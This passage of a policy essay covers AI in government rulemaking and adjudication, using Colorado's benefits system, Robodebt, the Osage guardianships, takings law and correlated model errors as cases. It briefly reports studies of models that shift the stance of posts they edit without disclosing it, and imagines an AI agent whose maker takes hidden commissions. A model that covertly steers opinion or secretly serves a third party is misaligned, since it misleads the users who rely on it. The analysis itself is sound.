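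Opponents doubt that review can make up for the lack of a human author. *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry's memo for Public Citizen, quotes the group Governing for Impact, which thinks courts could plausibly read the Administrative Procedure Act as requiring substantive human involvement. Under that reading, an agency that left rulemaking entirely to AI would break the law, however good the resulting rule was. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* argues that the Transportation Department's plan already goes that far, because models would make the decisions and staff would proofread them.

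Goodwin and Salem also object that a model may have given weight to a factor Congress excluded, such as a stereotype it picked up from internet forums, and the agency would have no way of knowing. Asking the supplier won't help much, because federal agencies mostly buy AI under rules for ordinary commercial goods. Those rules give agencies little power to demand information about training data that the supplier doesn't give other customers.

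This objection also applies to many human officials, who have prejudices too. Courts have dealt with this by judging the published reasons instead of the official's mind. A 200-page explanation used to take people who knew the subject months to write, so its existence was some evidence that they had thought about the rule. Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling: "[i]f you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." If Gemini can write such an explanation in 20 minutes, for this rule or for the opposite one, a court learns much less from reading it.

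However, AI also helps people challenge regulations. A tenants' union that could never have paid lawyers to go through 200 pages can use AI to look for a missing protection, and a draft that nobody checked carefully should contain more flaws. Even the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, which favours using AI to cut regulations, concedes that a court could strike down a rule over a small error that the agency could easily have corrected. Former federal officials gave a similar warning in Lee's report.

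An agency has to respond to every significant point in public comments, even if only one person makes it. Lee reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral. That helps to count opinions, but it could lead staff to miss the one engineer who explains why a valve will fail. Ascher suggests running the AI on old comments that staff have already analysed and comparing the results. Comment counts are also becoming easier to fake. Skerry reports that Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it.

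A reviewer probably satisfies current law if they have enough time, know the subject, and can reject the draft without penalty. According to Goodwin and Salem, SweetREX made rejecting a draft harder than accepting it. Government Executive (2025) quotes an expert who worried that officials would rely on an AI's answer because it seemed confident. Skilled staff who might have questioned such answers were leaving the government at the time.

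These checks also apply mainly to regulations. The Labor Department could change its advice on overtime without asking anyone, and software usually gets no public hearing. Two cases from long before today's language models show how much can go wrong without such checks.

### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, describes a computer system that Colorado began using in September 2004 to decide who should receive food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) and other benefits. Programmers had to translate thousands of pages of federal and state rules into code. By April 2007 they had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system, which made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

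One of these rules denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law imposed. Another made caseworkers ask applicants whether they were beggars, which had no legal bearing on their benefits. The legislature had not voted for these rules, and no agency had published them for comment. Citron argued that the programmers had in effect made new policy without the authority or training to do so. Many of them probably thought they were only entering existing policy into the system.

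Lawyers for benefit recipients sued the state, and Colorado corrected the system's rules in stages while still using it. The case meets the test for substantive drift almost perfectly, since the statutes stayed the same, people lost benefits for years, and nobody with the power to change the rules had decided to change them.

### Robodebt's averages

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong because of one calculation. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, and the law based each fortnight's payment on that fortnight's income. The government also had tax records, but these mostly gave a total for the year. From 2015 it compared the tax records with the reported income, and from 2016 software handled most of the process. If the totals didn't match and the person failed to explain why, the software divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as what the person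 had earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job and lives on benefits until June. She correctly reports that she now earns nothing. The software spreads her wages over the whole year, wrongly calculates that she earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits, and issues a demand for repayment. The average would have been right for someone with a steady income, but many people claim benefits because their income isn't steady.

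Government staff had used averages before, but usually with other evidence, such as payslips from an employer. Robodebt left recipients to find the payslips, sometimes from jobs they had left years earlier. The number of cases reportedly rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

A royal commission later found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled repeatedly that an average did not prove a debt. The government could have taken the question to a higher body by appealing against his rulings, but it didn't. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not use them, and the government kept sending the letters.

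In 2019 Madeleine Masterton sued the government in the Federal Court. The government reduced her debt to zero, which ended her case without a ruling. That November it conceded in the next case, Deanna Amato's, that it had no legal basis for demanding about A$2,750 from her. The same month, more than four years after the scheme began, it stopped raising debts from averages alone.

In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It repaid the money, dropped the remaining debts and added A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. In its 2023 report, the royal commission described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from families of people who had taken their own lives.

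Ministers approved Robodebt, so it was a deliberate policy, unlike Colorado's wrong rules. But only Parliament could replace the statute's fortnightly test, and it never voted to do so.

### What language models would change

Neither system used what people would now call AI. Colorado's programmers coded fixed rules, and Robodebt's central calculation divided annual income by 26. The two cases therefore don't show how often a current model would misread a benefits statute. A good model would very likely point out that an annual average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. But the government's lawyers noticed this in 2014 and officials went ahead anyway, so a more intelligent program would do little good if officials didn't want to hear what was wrong with their plan.

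Any central system would share other features of the two cases. One wrong rule affects every applicant, much as one model's bias affects every court that uses it. In both cases, people also had to prove the computer wrong, usually without knowing how it had reached its answer. Most of the people who got Robodebt letters were poor, and many paid the alleged debts.

In one respect, language models could make such errors harder to find. Investigators could count 900 wrong rules in Colorado because each was a piece of code they could compare with the law. If a model instead reads the statute again for each applicant, there is no faulty code to find. The model may refuse cancer patients slightly too often without any written rule against them, and this would be as hard to spot as the shrinking notice periods in Ana's town.

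The instructions can also replace the legal test, much as the division by 26 did. In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters, whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities fell under diversity, equity and inclusion. Officials were trying to eliminate such programmes. Government Executive reports that a lawsuit over the cancelled grants brought this to light. ChatGPT may have answered the question well, but officials had chosen a question that suited their purge and had nothing to do with the quality of the research.

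Abu Dhabi is trying a more careful design. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the emirate's government and OpenAI launched a system that turns written regulations into machine-readable rules. AI then checks routine cases against these rules and links each result to the clause it is based on. The first pilot handles food imports. Officials make the final decisions, and the government does not intend the system to decide on its own in cases that materially affect people's rights or access to essential services.

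The links would have helped in Colorado, because a caseworker who clicked on the income limit for cancer patients would have found no clause supporting it. They would help less where a clause exists but the system applies it too narrowly. An importer whose cheese shipment was rejected could see which clause the system had applied but might still need a lawyer to argue that the clause meant something else. Abu Dhabi plans to extend the system to construction permits, business licences and other fields, where more of the rules are likely to require judgment.

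### The case for AI in the agencies

People already lose out because of bad rules and overworked officials. In fiscal year 2024, American states' food stamp overpayments and underpayments totaled nearly 11% of the benefits they issued. Some families got too much and might have to repay it, while others got less than they were legally entitled to. An AI system that applied the rules correctly every time, requested missing payslips the same day and explained decisions in the applicant's language would bring benefits law in practice closer to the law as written.

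AI could also have caught many of Colorado's mistakes. Comparing 900 lines of code with the statutes they are supposed to implement is tedious for a lawyer, but current models can do much of it quickly. The models could invent thousands of applicants, work out from the statutes what each should receive, and compare those results with the system's before any real applicant depended on it.

Another promising use is finding rules that are out of date or contradict each other. In 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services used AI to search its own regulations and found nearly 300 broken cross-references and more than 50 requirements to submit paper documents in triplicate or quadruplicate. That November it published a rule to correct some of the errors. The example is modest, but most plans for AI-written rules have not led to a published regulation. The National Academy of Public Administration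 expects that machine-readable regulations would help officials spot duplication and help the public find the parts of a proposal that concern them.

Skerry is sceptical, arguing that agencies already know which rules they need to write but can't get them past corporate and political opposition. The argument has some merit. The asset limit for Supplemental Security Income, for example, is a clear case of policy drift that people can identify without AI. Americans who are elderly or disabled and have little income can receive this benefit only if they own very little. Congress set the limit for a single person at $2,000 in 1989 and had still not raised it in 2025, though prices had more than doubled.

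An AI search of the whole code would turn up many little-known examples of outdated rules, such as a fine that has become too small to deter anyone or a safety standard for equipment that no factory uses any more. If officials want the search to focus on deletions, the tool will suggest removing the outdated safety standard, even though workers may need a new one for the machines that replaced the old equipment. The Regulatory Review's *Robots Reviewing Agency Rules* (2021) reports law professor Catherine Sharkey's related concern that updating rules with AI could make government less transparent and accountable. Publishing the search instructions along with the results would partly address this concern.

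### Damp in Ana's flat

Ana's buyer pulls out, so she keeps the flat and lets it again. The tenancy statute requires her to keep it fit to live in, and a regulation adds that a rented home must be free of damp. In the past, when a tenant complained, an inspector came and looked at the walls.

The housing ministry now publishes guidance on damp, which AI drafted and an official approved. According to the guidance, a home with relative humidity below 60% is normally free of damp. The official considers this a sensible rule of thumb and expects inspectors to keep checking the walls. The ministry has also bought inspection software that reads a humidity sensor in each rented flat. The software's programmers needed a threshold, so they used 60%. If the humidity in a flat exceeds 60% on three days in a month, the software records the flat as damp and suspends the landlord's right to collect rent.

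Ana's new tenant dries his washing indoors all winter. The sensor reads 64%, although the walls are dry and he has no complaints. Ana's agent works out that an objection would take two months and cost her 2,000 in lost rent, while a ventilation fan costs 900. She buys the fan, so nobody hears her argument that the flat was free of damp, which is all the regulation requires.

The software helps a tenant on the third floor of the same building. Her sensor reads 80% humidity, and she gets her bathroom repaired within two weeks, although she was too afraid of her landlord to complain. On the ground floor, a family has black mould behind the children's beds, but their sensor is in the hallway, next to a radiator, and reads 52%. When they report the mould, the software checks the reading and closes the complaint.

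## Property titles that stay valid while their value and control shrink

The land register still named Ana as the owner even after the humidity software suspended her right to collect rent. Renner saw that unchanged rules of ownership gave factory owners more power than before, but the same rules can also leave an owner with less power.

This is possible because ownership is a bundle of separate powers that different people can hold. Ana's include the powers to live in her flat, rent it out, sell it, keep strangers out and decide whether to knock down a wall. A tenant can use a flat and shut the owner out, and an employee can use an office but can't sell it. The register mainly records who holds the title, so an owner can lose many of these powers while the entry stays the same.

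The economist Yoram Barzel built a theory on this gap. *The property rights model* (Barzel, 2012) uses "legal rights" for what the state assigns to a person and "economic rights" for the person's ability, in expected terms, to consume a thing or exchange it. People want economic rights, and legal rights help secure them. "In expected terms" means that the value of a right depends on how likely the person is to benefit from it. If a landlord is owed 1,000 but has a one in five chance of never being paid, the economic right is worth about 800, minus the cost of collecting from the tenant.

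*Economic Property Rights*, a later chapter by Barzel and Douglas Allen, argues that legal rights are neither necessary nor sufficient for economic ones. Squatters have some economic rights without a deed, though weak ones, because they can't expect much help from the police or courts. Someone robbed while walking through Central Park at night had a legal right to a pleasant walk, but that right didn't prevent the robbery.

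The economist Geoffrey Hodgson objects that Barzel and others who write this way describe possession, meaning control of a thing, and play down the legal rights that make it property. On Barzel's definition, even a successful car thief has economic rights over the car. Hodgson's objection matters because a title that currently brings its owner nothing can still give a court or legislature a reason to return the property.

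### Shareholders who own without controlling

Shareholders in large companies are the classic example of owners with little control. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, compared their position to that of a child who has an interest in how the family business does while a guardian controls it.

Gardiner Means sorted the 200 largest American non-financial companies at the end of 1929 by who could choose the board. Managers could choose it in 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth. A shareholder with a few hundred shares could skip the annual meeting or sign a proxy, a form that let a committee cast the votes. The managers appointed that committee, so they practically chose their own successors. Means admitted some of his classifications were only careful guesses.

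A year later, Berle and Means (1932) wrote in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* that an investor who gives up control like this may become "merely recipient of the wages of capital". Shareholders have still earned good returns, averaging roughly 10% a year before inflation on American shares since the 1920s. Shareholders who distrust the managers can usually sell within seconds. Federal law makes listed companies publish their accounts, and managers who let the share price sink risk a takeover.

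Owners can do well without control if they have reliable information and can sell easily. In *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism*, Behar (2026) argues that the US government is now undermining shareholders' rights to vote, obtain information and raise concerns with managers. This is an opinion piece, but if Behar is right, shareholders are losing some of the protections that made it safe to let others run their companies.

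### The Osage headrights

The Osage in Oklahoma had neither reliable information nor an easy way out. In 1906 Congress divided the surface of their reservation among the tribe's members but kept the oil and gas underneath in common ownership. Each of the 2,229 members received a headright, an equal share of the income from the minerals. People could inherit a headright but not buy or sell one (Library of Congress, 2021). According to Famous Trials, a website on legal history, the yearly payment per person rose from $221 in 1915 to $12,400 in 1923, roughly $200,000 in today's money. The Osage Nation's *Reign of Terror* reports 8,579 wells on the reservation by then.

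Many Osage could not spend this money as they liked. County courts appointed guardians, often local white lawyers or businessmen, for people they considered incompetent. A guardian could veto a purchase as small as a tube of toothpaste, according to Marketplace's *How government-mandated “guardianship” enabled the Osage murders* (2023).

The main statute (U.S. Congress, 1921) gave Osage adults with a certificate of competency their whole share every quarter. Adults without one got $1,000 a quarter, and the government invested the rest for them. But if such an adult had a guardian, the income went to the guardian. Congress only assumed that some Osage would have guardians and left the courts to choose whom to appoint, though popular accounts often say the law ordered guardians for them. In *Wright v. Lamb* (1924), the Oklahoma Supreme Court presumed that Congress had "full faith in the integrity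 of our county courts" and in the guardians they appointed.

Many guardians stole from the people they were supposed to protect. Some were shopkeepers who sold their wards unnecessary goods at three or four times the normal price, and others took kickbacks from car dealers. A government study estimated that by December 1924, $8 million had gone missing under about 600 guardians. The Interior Department sued 25 guardians that year, and all of them settled out of court.

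In November 1923 the Yankton Dakota writer Zitkala-Sa attended a court hearing and wrote of the "legal helplessness of a poor, rich Indian woman". The woman was Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee who had inherited one and a half headrights from her Osage husband. The headrights brought in at least $15,000 a year, but her guardian told her she had no money, and sometimes gave her $1.50 or $2.50 as a "personal loan". He took her car, emptied her house down to the kitchen stove, and placed a newspaper notice warning people not to give her credit. When her baby fell ill he refused to pay for care, and the baby died. Roberts wanted a different guardian and a court in another county. The judge refused to hear about her poverty and dismissed the case within half an hour.

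Because nobody could buy a headright, an outsider could get one only by inheriting it. William Hale, a local rancher, arranged the murders of several Osage people to get their headrights and money. His nephew Ernest Burkhart, who was married to an Osage woman named Mollie, helped him kill members of her family. The National Archives' *Records Pertaining to the Osage Indian Murders, Register of Guardians* shows Ernest as the guardian of his own children.

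Federal agents investigated only after Osage leaders had formally asked for help and paid the Justice Department $20,000, Marketplace reports. Congress also held hearings on the guardians, and in 1925 *An Act To amend the Act of Congress of March 3, 1921* took away much of their power. Guardians had 30 days to account under oath for the money and to return whatever they had received above $4,000 a year per adult. From then on, the interior secretary had to approve new guardians for Osage people without certificates, and a federal official had to agree to the guardians' spending. Anyone convicted of killing an Osage person lost the right to inherit from the victim.

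The law reduced the theft but didn't give the Osage full control. Between 1926 and 1930, those without certificates paid more than $2.3 million in medical bills that nobody checked. Guardianship for Native Americans ended in 1934, according to Marketplace. In 2011 the federal government paid the Osage $380 million to settle claims that it had mismanaged their assets.

Congress knowingly let guardians control the money, so that part of the loss was authorised. The guardians' theft comes closer to substantive drift, because the headrights stayed in Osage names while the losses went on for years, and no statute allowed guardians to enrich themselves. The titles still mattered, as Hodgson's objection would suggest. They left no doubt who owned the money, so Congress could order guardians to return it.

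### Guardians and AI managers

Ana's agent resembles an Osage guardian in some ways. It handles the money, deals with shops and officials, and tells her what it has done. If the company behind the agent takes commissions from repair firms, she may pay too much for a boiler, as the Osage did for cars. She might never find out, as the people with the weaker agent in Anthropic's trading experiment didn't notice their worse deals.

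But Ana chose her agent and can dismiss it. Racist laws imposed guardians on the Osage, who had to ask the court that appointed a guardian to remove him. The guardians wanted the money for themselves. An AI agent need not have that motive, and it can keep a complete record of every payment. A well-supervised agent would probably have served Martha Roberts far better than her guardian did.

The comparison becomes more worrying if Ana can no longer manage without an agent. Suppose the land register, the ministry and the insurers all stop accepting documents that people fill in themselves, and every agent on the market comes from a company that takes the same commissions. Ana could then choose which agent acts as her guardian, but she would have to have one.

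### What Ana's flat is worth

A title can lose most of its value without anyone stealing anything. In the invented example, rents in Ana's town have doubled since the dispute over damp, and her flat now lets for 2,000 a month, or 24,000 a year. Repairs, taxes and other ordinary costs take 4,000 a year, leaving her 20,000.

An investor who wants a 5% return would pay 400,000 for that income, since 5% of 400,000 is 20,000. In general, a steady, perpetual yearly income *N* is worth *N* / *r* at a discount rate of *r*. At 5%, each 1,000 of new yearly costs therefore lowers the flat's value by 20,000.

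Over several years, Ana faces four new costs. The agent's supplier starts charging 2,500 a year to file her documents in the format the ministry's software accepts. The ministry charges 3,000 for sensors and automated audits. The supplier then requires its customers to insure themselves against the agent's mistakes, which costs Ana 2,500. Finally, the ministry's software starts taking two months to clear each new tenant. Ana gets a new tenant every year, so she loses 4,000 in rent.

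| New yearly cost | Amount | Net income left | Value of the flat at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Agent fees | 2,500 | 17,500 | 350,000 |
| Compliance charges | 3,000 | 14,500 | 290,000 |
| Required insurance | 2,500 | 12,000 | 240,000 |
| Longer vacancies | 4,000 | 8,000 | 160,000 |

Ana's title is still fully valid, but the flat has lost 60% of its value. If she had borrowed 200,000 against it, she would now owe more than it is worth.

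The loss is this large partly because the example assumes that the costs last forever and that Ana can't raise the rent. If the costs all ended after five years, she would lose about 52,000, or 13%. If every landlord in town had the same costs, rents would probably rise and tenants would bear some of the loss. Part of the money might also pay for something useful, such as finding mould before a child gets ill.

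AI could also make the flat more valuable. If the agent saved 1,000 a year by catching leaks early and another 1,000 by finding tenants faster, Ana would net 22,000 and the flat would be worth 440,000. But even eliminating all 4,000 of her original costs would raise the value by only 20%, to 480,000, while new charges could reduce it to nothing. The value could rise further only if the rent rose, which could well happen if AI makes the country much richer.

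### Living on assets after AI does most of the work

If Ana also has a salary, she can probably cope with losing 12,000 a year. It would be much harder if the flat were her only income, and some economists expect many people to depend on their assets. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance of wages falling that low at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. It notes that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that advanced enough AI will let capital replace labour, so owners of capital would end up with almost all income.

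This would not help people who own little. Trammell and Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* points out that people with few savings could not support themselves if their jobs disappeared, and compares ways of redistributing the gains. People with substantial assets may not be safe either.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares human owners of capital to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital before the Industrial Revolution and still lost its dominance. Much of the new wealth came from factories and railways, and many industrialists needed little of the aristocrats' money because they started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Capital owners today would also find it hard to buy a share of everything, because index funds mostly hold established companies. A pension fund can reach some startups through venture funds,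 but middlemen take a cut at every step.

One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* replied that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Other readers pointed out that this leaves out families who lost everything to revolution or land reform. Another reply was that humans would keep most of their capital if their AI managers were completely loyal. This is a good answer to the problem of a dishonest agent, but it doesn't help much with the ministry's charges, which a loyal agent still has to pay.

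Owners also have to be able to make good decisions. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi lists this among the hidden assumptions in Trammell and Patel's scenario, along with everyone respecting property claims indefinitely. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he expects competition to push owners into letting AI decide for them, because those who don't will fall behind.

In Ana's case, everyone respects her claim to the flat and she makes no foolish decisions, yet she still loses 60% of its value. Anyone who plans to live on a legally protected asset also relies on the people and systems that administer it to pass on enough of the income. Whether AIs would have their own reasons to protect human property is a separate question.

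Economic growth could more than make up for the loss. If AI raised Ana's net income before the new charges to 100,000 and the charges took 60% of that, she would keep 40,000, twice what she started with. What she could buy with it would depend on prices, and heating and food could become expensive because Epoch AI expects land and energy to be the main constraints on such an economy. Because her flat stands on land, she would be better protected than someone with only cash.

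### When a loss counts as a taking

Since the state would have to compensate Ana for taking her flat, she might ask a court to treat her losses as a taking. In *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922), the US Supreme Court ruled that a regulation can amount to a taking if it goes "too far", even if the government seizes nothing. But Justice Holmes warned that government could hardly function if it had to pay for every fall in value that a general law caused.

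An owner is most likely to win compensation when the government permanently occupies even a small part of the property, or leaves land with no economically beneficial use. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a man had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before a new law stopped him from building houses on them. The Supreme Court held that the government must generally compensate an owner for a total loss of use like this.

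Courts decide most other claims under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which considers the size of the loss relative to the whole property, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. In *Penn Central*, the Supreme Court cited earlier cases in which owners had lost 75% and 87.5% of their property's value without compensation. Losing one power over the property usually doesn't entitle the owner to compensation either. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court let Congress ban the sale of old artefacts made with eagle feathers, partly because the owners could still keep them, display them and give them away.

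Under these rules, Ana might well lose even if a single regulation had cost her the whole 60%. Her actual claim is weaker. The agent fees and the insurance come from a private company, and the American rule on takings restrains only governments. That leaves a loss of 7,000 a year, or 35% of her original income. Of that, 3,000 is the ministry's charge, which it would describe as a user fee, and the Supreme Court said in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) that taxes and user fees are not takings. The remaining 20% comes from vacancies. In 2011, a federal appeals court rejected a claim over an 18% loss and noted that it knew of no case in which a court had found a taking when the loss was below 50%.

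A court can choose to consider several burdens together. In *Hutten-Czapska v. Poland* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found that Polish rules that kept rents below maintenance costs and made it hard for landlords to end leases had together violated the owner's property rights. But one state was responsible for all of those rules, whereas Ana would need a court to combine the burdens imposed by a ministry's slow software and a private company's prices. Judges also have good reason to be careful, because a very generous test could force the public to compensate landlords for having to remove mould.

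Under American law, Ana's best claim might concern the humidity sensor, if the ministry owns it and keeps it on her wall permanently. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her accept a cable company's wires and boxes on her building. The state's cable commission had set the usual compensation at one dollar.

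## How small reinterpretations accumulate

Ana's shorter notice period, her lost access to a judge and the fall in her flat's value had separate causes, and nobody planned their combined effect. In a large legal system, such changes might cancel out, with some helping landlords and others tenants. Human judges often misread statutes, and the law mostly stays the same. Whether this remains true under AI administration depends on whether the errors push the law in the same direction and how quickly someone corrects them.

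### Shared models

If a ministry's drafting agent and a court's judging agent run on the same model, that model's values and habits of reasoning affect both the regulation and the judgment that interprets it. Kolt calls the wider case a "legal monoculture", in which most legal texts and decisions come from a few AI models and so share their biases and errors.

A short formula illustrates how much sharing matters. *N* judges each estimate the right notice period, and each is typically off by *s* days. The correlation *r* measures how far their errors go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of the judges' average error, which is the square of its typical size, is:

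*s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *N*)

The term with *N* shrinks as more judges decide cases, but the *r* before it stays. In the earlier example of 100 judges who each misjudge the period by about 10 days, *r* was 0 and the average was typically off by 1 day. If *r* is 0.8, the average is typically off by about 9 days, so it is only slightly more accurate than a single judge.

The formula gives every judge equal influence, although one appeal court can matter more than 50 trial courts. It also omits any lean that all the judges share from the start, which would add to the error. Human judges aren't fully independent either, since they attend the same law schools and read the same textbooks. If their errors correlated at 0.2, the average would typically be off by 4.6 days. Sharing a very good model could be better than independence. If it cut each judge's typical error from 10 days to 1, the average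 would typically be off by 1 day even if all the errors were identical, and each litigant would get a much more accurate judgment.

Researchers have found that AI models' errors are fairly highly correlated, though most of the evidence comes from outside law. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

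*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, which were asked to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Five small open models, each given two styles of prompt, served as ten judges. Their errors correlated at 0.21, so together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correlated at 0.56, so those three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. But each of the three was right more than 90% of the time, while the ten averaged 63%, so a court choosing between the two groups should still choose the three despite their more correlated errors.

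Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Part of the gap probably comes from how Spiro measured errors, because two forecasters who answer 50% to every question will have identical errors, however independently they think.

The closest evidence from law is *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* by Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026). They asked 26 models and roughly 250 people what would be legally reasonable in 25 situations. The models broadly tracked the people but usually agreed with each other more. Asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, nearly all of them answered 24 hours. In several cases their median answer was also more favourable to the government or to companies:

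| What is reasonable? | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detaining an immigrant for deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Barring a former employee from working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and some of the differences may reflect better knowledge of the law. American law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and a California statute presumes that 24 hours' notice is reasonable. But a model that answers 24 hours everywhere would apply California's rule in places where legislators had left the question to judgment. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to reply with only a number, without the facts of a case, so a current model with a full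 case file might do better.

Routine editing can also push many texts in the same direction. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small Google model improved people's posts on contested topics. On every topic, its edits shifted the stance in a consistent direction. Models in the study expressed a positive opinion of atheism but tended to edit posts against it, so asking a model for its opinion would not have revealed the shift. A clerk who has a model tidy a paragraph about tenants could unintentionally shift the paragraph's stance in the same way.

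Critics of algorithmic monoculture usually give the example of hiring, where they fear that an applicant whom one algorithm rejects will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. This reply doesn't carry over to courts, because no fixed number of tenants has to win. If every court shortens the notice period, more families have to move out early. Their argument that a shared algorithm can make bias easier to detect applies better to law, because investigators who wanted to know why notice periods were shrinking would have one tool to examine instead of a thousand judges.

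### Precedent and training data

Errors build up over the years only if they feed into later decisions, as they have long been able to do in law through precedent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares precedent to training data in AI, since in both cases the past guides what comes next. Precedent can be stricter, because it sometimes requires judges to follow decisions they disagree with.

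A single trial judgment about a notice period usually does not bind other courts. Lawyers still cite such judgments to show what is normal, and in some legal systems a long series of similar decisions gains authority of its own. This makes sense if many judges reached the same view separately. If one model drafted 100 such judgments, a later judge who counts them will still count 100, even though they are closer to one decision published 100 times.

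The judgments may also end up in the training data of the next model. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that public data increasingly includes AI output, so errors could compound with each generation of models. Researchers have studied an extreme version called model collapse, in which models trained on their own output gradually lose information about the original data. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that rare events vanish. In tenancy law, a rare event might be the decision to give the family 90 days because of the school year.

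In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a measure of social bias rose from 0.51 to 1.02 as a model was repeatedly trained on synthetic text, and the bias worsened before general test scores fell. A court that checked only whether its new AI tool still passed the old general tests could miss this increase in bias.

A model can pick up a trait from text that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which a model instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote sequences of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too. The paper's title attributes this to LoRA, a method of adjusting a model that takes relatively little compute, so the effect may not occur with other kinds of training.

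Other results are more reassuring. *Context Collapse* reports that many catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training setups. According to *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), earlier work found that errors can stay limited when developers add synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it. Law should be close to this case, because courts keep their old judgments. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) examined whether particular traits grow stronger when models, including some with up to 70 billion parameters, train on their own output. "Idempotent" means that repeating a step has no further effect, so the title suggests that such traits mostly don't keep growing.

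None of this work is about court judgments, and a court's tool can drift without any retraining. The one in Ana's town looks up recent judgments for each new case, so within a year it is drawing on judgments it drafted itself. The archive of older human judgments doesn't help if the tool and the lawyers both rely on recent ones.

### How far the meaning can move

A second formula illustrates how a small yearly push adds up. Let *x* be the distance in days between the current notice period and the original one, and *b* the number of days by which the tool shortens the period each year. The correction rate *k* is the share of the existing distance that appeals, critics and legislators undo each year. Then:

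*x*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *k*) × *x*(*t*) + *b*

The distance stops growing when each year's correction equals each year's push, which happens at *b* / *k*. If the tool takes 1 day a year off the notice period and people undo 20% of the distance each year, the period settles 5 days below where it began. If they undo only 2%, it settles 50 days below, although the tool is equally biased in both cases.

These two futures are hard to tell apart in the first few years. The distances are 2.4 and 2.9 days after three years, but 4.5 and 9.1 days after ten. An official who found a drift of less than three days in the early figures would learn very little about where it was heading.

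The formula is much simpler than a real legal system. In Ana's town, the tool shortened the period by 3 days a year and nobody corrected it, so the period fell by 15 days in five years. With a correction rate of 2%, the formula predicts that the period would eventually settle 150 days below the original 60, which is impossible. Judges would refuse to sign long before that, so correction probably speeds up once the results look absurd. Correction also tends to come in jumps, when a higher court rules or a legislature acts, and a new version of the tool might lengthen the period instead.

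On the other hand, people forget. A judge appointed after five years of drift may think 45 days has always been normal and correct unusual drafts towards it. The formula also assumes the original meaning is right, which it may not be. In Canada, correcting every departure from the original meaning would have kept women out of the Senate.

### When paperwork becomes proof of compliance

Courts correct less when they judge a regulated party's compliance by the structures it created itself. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this in American employment law and called it legal endogeneity. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination without defining it in much detail, and employers responded with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that these structures became symbols of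 compliance, first within organizations and later in the courts. In the federal court opinions they studied, from 1965 to 1999, judges increasingly deferred to the structures without examining whether they worked.

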